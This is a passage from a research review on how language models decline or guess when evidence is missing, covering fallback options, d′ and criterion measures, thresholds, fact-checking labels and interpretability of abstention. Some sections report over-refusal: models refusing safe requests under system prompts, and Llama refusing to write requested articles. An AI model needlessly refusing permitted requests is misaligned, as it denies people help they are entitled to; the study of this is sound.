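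Good calibration on ordinary questions did not prevent this. On human rights cases with exactly one violated article, the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points on average. A developer who checked only such cases would have no reason to distrust a confidence of 0.87.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also decline by refusing a request and returning no probabilities. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, so its figures in the first two rows cover only the lists it answered. When Munot added a "none of the above" option to one refused request, the model answered it.

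### When a near miss passes as an answer

Some of the human rights cases may be open to debate, but arithmetic problems have definite answers. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave Jev 100 problems of the form a + b − c, each with three numbers to choose from and the option "None". Jev chose the right number 99% of the time when it was listed. When it wasn't, Jev chose "None" only 7% of the time. For example, Jev picked 639 for 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, when the options were 642, 639, 644 and "None".

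The name of the option made little difference. Jev correctly rejected 9% of the lists with "Other" and 6% with "None of the above". Moving the option didn't help much either. But when Zhong and colleagues gave Jev the result of the calculation, it rejected every wrong list. When it judged each number in a separate yes/no question, it correctly rejected all three numbers in 99% of the problems.

Jev could therefore tell that 639 was wrong, yet still chose it from a list. It may have been choosing the number closest to a rough estimate. In 50 problems about stock levels, Jev rejected 20% of the lists when the wrong numbers were within 5 of the right one, and 88% when they were about 200 away. Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, got all 100 sums right both with and without the correct number on the list.

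Decision models also differ in how readily they reject every option on a list. Lu and Wu (2026), in *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, compared two decision models, Jev and Laya, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Each had to match a user's request to one of ten purposes, such as booking a flight, or choose "none". The table shows how often each model chose "none" when a request was outside the system's scope and when its purpose was on the list. The d′ and c values count "none" as the "yes" answer.

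| Model | Out-of-scope requests rejected | Answerable requests rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 99.0% | 48.8% | 2.4 | −1.1 |
| Jev | 75.0% | 3.1% | 2.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 2.4% | 2.3 | +0.8 |

Laya looks best in the first column and worst in the second. The three models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of request apart, as measured by d′. Laya leaned toward rejecting, while the others leaned toward choosing something from the list.

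### The Paired Fallback Robustness test

A developer can state exactly which cases belong under "other" instead of leaving the model to judge whether anything on the list fits. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the Paired Fallback Robustness test to check whether decision models follow such a rule. No evidence is missing in this test, because the prompt lists every category and each input belongs to exactly one of them, so there is always one right option.

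The test uses each input four times. One input, "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?", belongs to the category "distance". The model chooses from 16 options, consisting of 15 single categories and "Other", which covers all remaining categories. In the first assignment, "distance" is one of the 15, so the model should choose it. In the second, "mountain" replaces "distance" on the list, so the correct choice is "Other".

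Each assignment comes in two wordings. The union wording lists every category that "Other" covers, while the complement wording defines "Other" as any category the remaining options do not represent. Both describe the same set of categories, so the right answer doesn't change. A model passes only if it gets all four requests right.

In the Denver example, the decision model Intern-Decision correctly chose "distance" under both wordings when that option was on the list. When it wasn't, the model chose "Other" under the union wording but "mountain" under the complement wording.

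Xie and colleagues tested four models with about 4 billion parameters each on three collections of text. The table shows how often the models were right on TREC50, which has 500 questions in 50 categories. The first figure in the middle columns is for the union wording and the second is for the complement wording.

| Model | Category on the list | Category under "Other" | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
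| Intern-Decision | 80.4% / 83.8% | 59.4% / 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Kev | 84.2% / 87.6% | 88.0% / 74.0% | 64.0% |
| SemIf | 82.0% / 83.4% | 72.8% / 60.4% | 45.6% |
| JevK5 | 82.8% / 85.4% | 57.8% / 24.2% | 20.8% |

On the other two collections, the share with all four right ranged from 33.5% to 81.0%, and Kev did best on both.

A model could fail because it doesn't recognise the category. To check this, Xie and colleagues had Intern-Decision sort the same 500 questions into all 50 categories, and it sorted 329 correctly. On those 329, with the complement wording, it was right 97.9% of the time when the category was on the list but only 23.1% of the time when the correct answer was "Other".

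Even telling the model the category did not always help it choose "Other" correctly. With the category supplied, JevK5 made no errors on TREC50 when that category was on the list. When the right answer was "Other", it chose it 71.1% of the time with the union wording and 14.8% with the complement wording. Removing the question and leaving only the category raised the complement figure to 50.0%, so the text of the question probably drew the model toward a related option. Another model, OpenJev, showed a similar pattern on a simpler task with six categories and four options. It was always right when the category was on the list, but chose "Other" correctly only 43.4% and 41.0% of the time.

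Kev shows that a decision model can follow such rules, so the failures aren't inherent in choosing from a list. When the model received only the category of each bank customer's message, it got both assignments right for 99.2% of messages with the union wording and 98.4% with the complement wording.

### Equivalent wordings and the place of "Other"

A different wording can change many of a model's answers without changing its average score much. On CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, JevK5 correctly chose "Other" 57.3% of the time with one wording and 59.1% with the other. Yet the wording changed its choice for a third of the requests where "Other" was right, and these changes almost cancelled out in the average.

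The position of "Other" could reverse the effect of the wording. When "Other" came first, JevK5 chose it correctly 41.4 percentage points less often with the complement wording than with the union wording. When it came eleventh, JevK5 chose it correctly 35.2 points more often with the complement wording. Averaged over the four positions in this comparison, the difference was 0.3 points. The differences at the first and eleventh positions are far larger than the few points that Han and Ling found with three options, so position may matter considerably in a long list.

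The fallback option's name also mattered, unlike in Jev's sums. On TREC50, SemIf used the fallback correctly 53.1% of the time when it was called "Other", but only 29.7% when it was called "None". "None of the above" helped Intern-Decision. No name or wording was best for every model.

Some applications use the fallback to hand a difficult request to a stronger but more expensive model. Xie and colleagues gave the four decision models estimates of how well a fast and a slow model would do, the extra cost of the slow one, and the weight to put on cost. The rule was to defer to the slow model if

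quality of slow model − weight × extra cost > quality of fast model

The test used 128 questions, each asked once with a weight that made deferring right and once with a weight that made it wrong. No model got both versions of any question right. SemIf and JevK5 chose the fast model every time, so it was their default answer.

In one case, the fast model had an estimated quality of 0.80 and the slow one 0.95, with an extra cost of 0.20 and a weight of 0.5. Subtracting the weighted cost from the slow model's quality gives 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which is more than 0.80, so Kev should have deferred to the slow model, but it chose the fast one. As with Jev's sums, the models did better when ordinary software handled the arithmetic. Kev and JevK5 got every pair right when Xie and colleagues supplied the two totals.

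### Changing the threshold

Decision models return probabilities, so a developer can change how the software uses them without retraining the model, for example by choosing the fallback whenever its probability passes a threshold, even if another option scores higher. Zhong and colleagues used 20 separate problems to choose a threshold of 3% for Jev's "None" option. On the 100 sums, correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy when the right number was listed fell from 99% to 97%. Jev had rarely chosen "None", but it had usually given that option a higher probability when the right number was missing than when it was listed.

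A threshold that works for one task may be useless for another. Lu and Wu chose a threshold for Jev on a task about types of encyclopedia entry, then used it to sort texts by emotion. Jev rejected 92.2% of the lists that lacked the right emotion, but also 69.3% of those that contained it. The threshold chosen for emotions was so high that Jev never rejected anything on the other tasks. Choosing a new threshold for each task helps, but requires examples with known answers.

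A threshold also reduces one error while increasing the other. For Intern-Decision on TREC50 with the complement wording, a threshold raised the correct use of "Other" from 22.6% to 75.6%, but it also raised needless use from 1.4% to 20.6%. The d′ values before and after are 1.4 and 1.5, so the model chose "Other" more readily but distinguished cases that needed it from cases that didn't about as well as before.

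### Classifying first and mapping afterwards

Another fix is to have an ordinary program, rather than the model, apply the fallback rule. The model chooses a category from the full list, and the program then looks up whether that category has its own option or belongs under "Other". The wording of the rule no longer matters, because the model isn't given the rule.

With this method, Intern-Decision got both assignments right for 65.8% of the TREC50 questions, compared with 21.0% when it applied the complement wording itself. The remaining errors came from misclassification. When the right category had its own option, the program still sent 22.8% of the questions to "Other" because the model had put them in a wrong category that fell under "Other".

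The method also needs a model that can handle the full list. Intern-Decision accepts at most 62 options, too few for the 77 categories of bank messages or the 150 kinds of request in CLINC150. The method does not help with requests that fit no known category unless the full list includes an option for them, because the first step otherwise forces the model to choose a known category.

Xie and colleagues also let the model decide but marked each category as regular or fallback in a table. This raised the share of CLINC150 requests for which JevK5 got both assignments right from 55.8% to at least 80.4% with either wording. But Kev, which already did well on the bank messages, fell from 87.5% to 80.8% with the union wording.

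Asking a separate yes/no question about each option worked for Jev's sums, but it is not a general solution either. Munot tested it on lists with several correct choices, where the task was to select all of the correct choices and no others. Even with the best threshold for each method, separate questions did worse than a single list in eight of nine comparisons.

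## Instructions that change which error the model makes

A developer who can't retrain a model or change its options can still add an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not guess" or "when in doubt, answer no". The instruction might help the model distinguish between cases, which would raise its sensitivity (d′). Or it might only make one answer more likely in every case, which would shift its criterion (c), reducing one kind of error and increasing the other.

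When Handler and colleagues added a safety rule, most models picked fewer wrong answers to medical questions with no right option and lost almost no accuracy on questions that still had one. Error counts alone can mislead here, because better judgement and a change in how much evidence a model needs before it picks an answer could produce much the same result.

For example, a model with a d′ of 2 and a c of +1.5 (with abstention as the "yes" answer) would abstain on 31% of the questions with no right option and 0.6% of the intact ones. If the instruction lowers c to +1, those rates rise to 50% and 2.3%. Correct abstentions increase by 19 points and needless ones by less than 2, but the model is no better at telling the two kinds of question apart, because its d′ is still 2.

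### System prompts and refusals

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured both quantities while changing only the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The models had to refuse unsafe requests and help with safe ones. This resembles the problem of missing evidence, because the model should decline in some cases and not in others, but the study doesn't test missing evidence itself. A refusal counts as the "yes" answer, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

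The researchers wrote eight types of system prompt with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, or answering only when the evidence supports it. Each type came in three levels of detail. The vague version named only the priority, and the explicit version stated when to apply it. The third version added a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure whether a request is safe. Ten open models answered 850 requests under every prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

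The table shows the average d′ and c for each level of detail. The last two columns are the refusal rates that these averages imply.

| Prompt | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with default | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

Each added level of detail made the models refuse significantly more readily, but the differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. Twelve of the 13 models refused more readily with the most detailed prompts than with the vague ones.

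The type of prompt had a larger effect. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering, and it was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. After allowing for the other factors, prompt type explained 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% of that in d′. The level of detail explained 19% and 1%, respectively. The choice of model explained over 90% of both, so a developer who needs better discrimination can gain more by changing the model than by changing the prompt.

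The prompt type closest to "do not guess" told the model to answer only when the evidence supports it. Its average d′ was 2.25, compared with 2.46 for prompts to answer directly. Prompts to ask for clarification also had a lower d′, at 2.28. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, in which only an outright refusal counts as "yes". A model that responds to an unsafe request by asking what the user intends has not helped with it, but its response counts as a miss. Prompts to clarify raised such questions from 32% to 47% of all responses, so they could lower d′ even if the models recognised unsafe requests equally well.

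The labels are also imperfect. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the responses into refusals, clarifying questions and other types. A human checked 105 of the final labels and agreed with 69% of them.

### Stating how common each answer is

A prompt can state the base rate (how often each answer is right) instead of setting a default. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Some prompts gave the share of AI texts in the study as 20%, 50% or 80%.

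Bayes' rule shows how much such a statement should matter. After reading a text, the odds that an AI wrote it equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more likely an AI is to write that text than a human is. A stated AI share of 20% puts the initial odds at 1 to 4, and a share of 80% puts them at 4 to 1, which is 16 times as high. The text is the same in both cases, so the final odds should also be 16 times as high.

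For example, if a text's style is twice as common in AI writing, the probability that an AI wrote it should be 33% with the lower share and 89% with the higher one. Laubrock works with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into an addition:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

A model that combines the stated share with the text in this way should raise its log-odds by 2.77 for every text, however clear or ambiguous.

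The base models reacted too little, with average increases of 0.18 to 1.40, which multiply the odds by 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models reacted too much, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93, which multiply the odds by 39 to about 56,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, had an increase of 1.21, about the same as its base model.

Some of this overreaction reflects a general change in confidence, since the post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in response to the texts themselves. Relative to how much a model's log-odds differed between texts, the effect of the stated share still grew in five of the six families, but by much less. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as Gemma 3 4B's increase fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt named the human share first. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point rather than a rule for every sensible judge, because a stated base rate may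 be out of date.

In the same experiment, the statement shifted the models' criterion more consistently than their sensitivity (d′). Laubrock compared the 20% and 80% prompts in 72 combinations of model, text type and answer order. The criterion moved toward "AI" in 48 of them. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so its criterion had no room to move. Answers varied enough under both prompts in 14 combinations. The criterion shifted reliably in all of these, but d′ did so in only 3, and its average change across the 14 was 0.10. Over all 72 combinations, d′ changed reliably in 28, but not in a consistent direction.

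Swapping the order of the two answers in the question moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, even though the order gives the model no information. Changing the stated base rate from 20% to 80%, which does give the model information, moved it by 1.19. So when a new instruction changes a model's answers, a developer can't assume that the model responded to the instruction's meaning.

Many of the models could barely tell the human texts from the AI ones, and stating the base rate can hide this. If 80% of the texts are AI-written, a model that always answers "AI" is right 80% of the time even though its d′ is 0.

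### Moving the criterion without a prompt

A model's criterion also depends on the model. Dong and colleagues described a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool was wise. The same humidifier would make a dangerously wet room worse, so knowing what a humidifier does isn't enough to answer. Of 21 models for which the data gave a precise criterion, 18 answered "yes" less often than they should have. Nearly all models tested with five other wordings still leaned the same way.

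Such a lean could be a reluctance to act or a preference for the word "no". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the tool is a good idea. The preference for "no" accounted for most of the lean in 4 of 16 models. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after the researchers allowed for this preference. An instruction to act more boldly would address the reluctance, whereas rewording the question might be enough for the four models that mostly preferred "no".

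The researchers then changed the criterion directly by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, a method called steering. In a test of when to call a tool, steering raised Mistral-24B's call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion, c, from +0.39 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell by 3 points. Gemma-2-9b, which had shown the strongest bias against calling the tool among the five models tested, called it slightly more often after steering and kept its accuracy.

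Training four models to imitate their own steered copies made the shift permanent without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on the right answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

Cacioli tested whether raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, moves only the criterion. Three small models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Cacioli used AUC to measure how well the probability a model gave its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation.

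Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest moved the criterion, but it also raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. A change in the criterion alone would have left AUC the same. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, since accuracy fell at the same time, from 59% to 34% in one case. A high temperature changes the answers and probably adds many improbable wrong ones that are easy to tell from right ones. A higher sensitivity score is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the change being tested also alters which answers the model gets right.

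### Silence in fact-checking

Fact-checking software compares a claim with a body of evidence and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the right label is "not enough evidence". A system that answers "refuted" in that case makes a closed-world assumption about a source that may be incomplete.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) designed the evaluation in *LLMpedia* to avoid this. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia, using separate labels for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't settle. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it labeled 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable.

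If the researchers had counted claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts as false, the error rate would have been about 32% instead of 1.2%. Neither figure is the true error rate, because some of those claims are probably false and checking them against Wikipedia doesn't show how many.

Having the third label doesn't guarantee that the checker uses it correctly. A person reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and considered only 24 of the claims refuted. The reviewer must have rejected at least 9 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts. Because so few claims were refuted overall, these errors hardly affect the main result, but they would matter in a collection with many false claims.

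### Defaulting to "not enough evidence"

A rule can also push too many claims into the "not enough evidence" category. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) had a language model and a small classifier judge 2,035 scientific and clinical claims from the same retrieved sentences. The classifier judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The researchers kept the verdict when the two systems agreed and labelled the claim "not enough evidence" when they disagreed. That label was correct for 50.4% of the claims.

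| Language model | Accuracy, alone / with rule | "Not enough evidence", alone / with rule | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81% / 75% | 63.9% / 71.8% | 133 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% / 75% | 60.0% / 69.8% | 145 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 77% / 72% | 48.2% / 63.7% | 178 | 77 |

With "not enough evidence" as the "yes" answer, the published results imply that the rule lowered the criterion c by about 0.3 to 0.5, which is the intended lean toward caution, but also reduced sensitivity, lowering d′ by about 0.2 to 0.4. The default to "unknown" that Min and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B also moved the criterion but left d′ almost unchanged.

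This was likely because disagreement was a poor sign of missing evidence. The classifier correctly labelled only 5% of the claims that lacked evidence, because the method for combining its judgements did not account for how likely each sentence was to be neutral. In 75% to 89% of the disagreements, the language model's answer was already "not enough evidence", so the rule changed nothing. In the rest, the rule usually discarded a correct verdict.

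The rule did make "supported" verdicts somewhat more reliable. Llama's were right 91% of the time instead of 87%, but the model found only 58% of the supported claims instead of 74%. That tradeoff might suit a user for whom a false "supported" would do serious harm.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the share of claims that had enough evidence for a verdict. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on the claims from SciFact, all of which had enough evidence. It fell by only 1 to 3 points on the claims from CliniFact, about two thirds of which had too little.

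### Too many "refuted" verdicts

Other systems lean toward "refuted". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of systems on four sets of claims. One set, AVeriTeC, consists of real political and social media claims, and nearly 60% of its training labels are "refuted". The models gave that label too often. Favouring the most common label can raise accuracy on a test with the same mix of labels, but it is a disadvantage when the mix changes.

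Usmanova and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that incomplete evidence often seems to contradict a claim. If so, the systems treat missing evidence as evidence against the claim.

The lean was strongest on ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate. Llama 3.1 70B labelled over 85% of the claims "refutes", although that label was correct for fewer than 20%. The researchers hadn't trained it on these labels, so the training mix can't explain the result. They suspect that the model tends to treat any claim about the climate as false. Given only the claims, it got 24% right, no better than random guessing, compared with 44% when it also had retrieved passages.

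On claims in informal or scientific language, the language models' main error was giving too many "not enough information" answers. The retrieved text was often related to the claim but didn't settle it.

An answer of "not enough information" may be a correct reading of poor evidence even when it counts as an error. In a small test with 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude Opus 4.8 got 81% right from the claim alone, 38% with retrieved passages and 87% with the evidence that human annotators had found. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the drop to bad retrieval. But if the passages don't address a claim, a model that judges only the passages should answer "not enough information", and this answer is marked wrong whenever the annotators found better evidence.

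### A biased prompt with little effect

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that biased instructions barely changed the verdicts of a fact-checking system called HerO. The system has a language model write an imaginary article about the claim, then searches for real documents that resemble the article and uses them to judge the claim. Bakke and Heggelund told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write articles that supported the claim, opposed it or gave a balanced view.

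About half of the documents each version's searches returned were unique to that version, but the share of each verdict stayed within 4 percentage points of the ordinary system's. Supportive articles raised the share of the 500 claims judged "supported" from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the "refuted" share by the same amount. The opposing and balanced articles changed no share by more than 0.8 points.

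This result doesn't contradict the studies in which instructions moved the criterion, because the biased instruction applied only to the articles and the prompt for the verdict stayed the same. It suggests that a biased search doesn't necessarily bias the verdict, but it can't show what would happen if a developer told the model to favour "refuted" when judging the claim.

The manipulation was also weaker than intended. Llama refused to write at least one of the supportive articles for 94 of the 500 claims, and at least one of the opposing articles for 2. Totals can stay similar even when individual verdicts change, because the changes can cancel out.

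Removing the search had a much larger effect. When Llama judged the same claims from memory, it answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them, compared with 2.4% for the full system. With the search, "refuted" verdicts rose from 133 to 334 and "supported" ones from 99 to 142. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the documents may not explain the whole change. Still, a model that is cautious when a developer tests it without documents may be less cautious with them.

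### When an instructed default is reasonable

A default can be sensible if its author knows how often each answer is right when the evidence is missing and how harmful each error is. For the 80 files in the patient archive that don't mention smoking, defaulting to "no" misses 30 smokers, and defaulting to "yes" wrongly labels 50 non-smokers. If missing a smoker is twice as harmful as inviting a non-smoker to a lung check, "no" does as much harm as 60 needless invitations, compared with 50 for "yes". "Yes" is the better default whenever missing a smoker is more than 50/30, or about 1.7, times as harmful as a needless invitation.

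Someone could also follow up all 80 files. This is better than defaulting to "no" if the burden of each follow-up is less than 30/80, or about 38%, of the harm from missing a smoker.

The base rate has to come from the cases where the evidence is missing. Half of the 120 patients with a note on smoking were smokers, but only 37.5% of those without a note were. A clinic that relied on the documented files would overestimate the number of smokers among the rest. The rate for patients without a note is often unknown because nobody has checked, and it may differ at another hospital where doctors keep notes differently. Following up a random sample of these patients gives an estimate of the rate.

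Without such figures, a default mostly hides what the clinic doesn't know. An assumed "no" looks the same as a documented one, so nobody knows which files to check when estimating the base rate. If the clinic stores "not stated" and applies the default only when it needs a decision, it can change the default later without having the model read the files again.

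## What happens inside the model when it answers instead of declining

The prompts and thresholds described so far change how often a model declines, but they don't show how it comes to answer or decline. To study this, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict something from the activations, such as whether a question can be answered. In steering, which Dong and colleagues used to make models call tools more often, researchers change the activations and check how the output changes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering can show that a pattern in the activations affects the answer, although a large change may have effects that don't occur in normal use.

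### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure by that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be on by default, because features that respond to almost any message from a user activate them. Unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

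To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known and is one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, and suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline.

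Post-training probably created the default. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

The interventions show that these features can change the answer, but only for a few prompts in one model. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, other researchers found similar features in a small open model and confirmed their role by intervention.

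### Neurons that respond to ambiguous questions

"Who was the president in 1989?" has no single answer unless the user names a country. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters many such questions, along with versions that supplied the missing detail. Probes told the two kinds apart 91% to 97% of the time. Much of the signal came from one neuron (a single unit of the network) in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B.

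The clear versions contain extra words, so the neurons may partly respond to specific wording. Probes using only these neurons classified 89% to 98.5% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions also tend to be specific.

Steering gave evidence that the neurons affect behaviour. From each of two collections, the researchers took 500 ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly. Changing only the one or three neurons made the models decline or ask for clarification in 12% to 52% of cases, and changing the whole layer did so in 54% to 93%. The opposite change made the models directly answer 17% to 56% of the questions they had declined.

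Zhang and colleagues did not test steering on clear questions, so their results don't show whether it would also cause needless abstentions. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested this in two small models in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They computed one steering pattern from pairs of clear and ambiguous questions, and another from pairs of questions about real and invented things, such as *Pride and Prejudice* and a novel that doesn't exist. In Qwen3-4B, adding either pattern at certain layers made the model decline more often, both when it should have declined and when it should have answered.

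The two patterns overlapped only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). A model may therefore represent an ambiguous question and a missing fact in largely different ways. *Knowing When Not to Answer* found that a probe for missing information works across datasets with the same kind of gap, but could not determine whether questions that nobody can answer share the same signal.

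### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. It tests ten open models on questions that nobody can answer, questions given with a passage that lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with one supporting document removed. Each set also includes answerable questions.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The researchers listed 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and defined a margin:

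margin = highest score of any other word − highest score of an abstention word

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

A model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks that process the information at each word. Each component adds its output to a running total, so the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. The researchers attached a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on) to each of the most promising components. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the dials toward 1 and, in a separate run, toward 0. The components whose dials resisted the push form the "commit-abstain circuit", which contains between 2% and 12% of each model's components.

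The researchers called components that were hard to turn off "commitment-promoting" and those that were hard to turn on "abstention-promoting". To test the second group, they multiplied its output by up to three. The table shows how often each model was about to answer an unanswerable question.

| Model | Normal | Abstention group tripled | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 23.3 |
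| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 20.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 10.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 8.7 |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 2.3 |

The two Gemma models hardly changed, probably because their margins started much further above zero. When they were about to give a false answer, their average margin was about 11 to 12, compared with 1.5 to 3.6 in the other models. Tripling the abstention group lowered it only to about 8.

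On average, false answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. If abstention counts as the "yes" answer, d′ calculated from these averages rises from 1.0 to 1.1, and c falls from about 0 to −0.3. Amplifying the commitment group instead raised c to +0.3 and left d′ at 1.0. These interventions mainly moved the criterion, c, as most of the prompt instructions did.

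Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push toward answering builds up in the earlier layers and that the signals for abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse it. Even when the model abstained, the contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers. The researchers also multiplied each group's output by up to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment group eliminated nearly all needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstention group still left many false answers. Part of this difference may come from the measure. If such a large change scrambles the output, the top-scoring word is unlikely to be one of the 17 abstention words, so the output is counted as an answer.

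The groups' names can also mislead. A component that pushes toward declining only when a question has no answer counts as "commitment-promoting", because its contribution to the margin is higher on answerable questions. This could explain why removing the commitment group switched 31.7% of all cases from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, a result the researchers call counterintuitive.

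### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

The circuit's activity contained more information about whether a question was answerable than the models' decisions reflected. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the published figures imply that false answers also fell, to about 25%. Together, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, up from 1.0. The same kind of classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time.

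Some of this gain may come from recognising the style of a question. The gain was 22 points on questions that nobody can answer, many of which are about the future or unsolved problems and may be recognisable by their wording. It was only 7 to 8 points on the two sets where the model had to notice a gap in the supplied text. It averaged 6.9 points on two datasets that the classifier had not seen in training.

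In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged the model's activations for texts that contained the answer to a question and for texts that did not, and used the difference between the averages to score new texts. In 83% of cases, the score correctly identified whether a text contained the answer. On a different dataset, accuracy fell by less than 3 points on average and was still higher than when they asked the model whether the text was sufficient. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that the deep layers of vision-language models also clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but this signal does not guide what the models write.

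A model can therefore represent that it lacks evidence and still answer. However, these classifiers learned from labelled examples, and the patterns they use may not affect whether the model answers or declines. The steering and amplification experiments show only that some related activity affects this.

### A threshold on confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their own confidence to decide when to abstain. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them right. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, calibrated using other questions.

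In the second phase, the researchers added a fifth option for declining and warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, but its right answers fell too, from 63.7% to 30.0%. The more confident it had been in the first phase, the less often it declined, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. The researchers call this an implicit threshold because no instruction had set it. Confidence predicted whether the model declined far better than question difficulty did, but this part of the study shows only a correlation.

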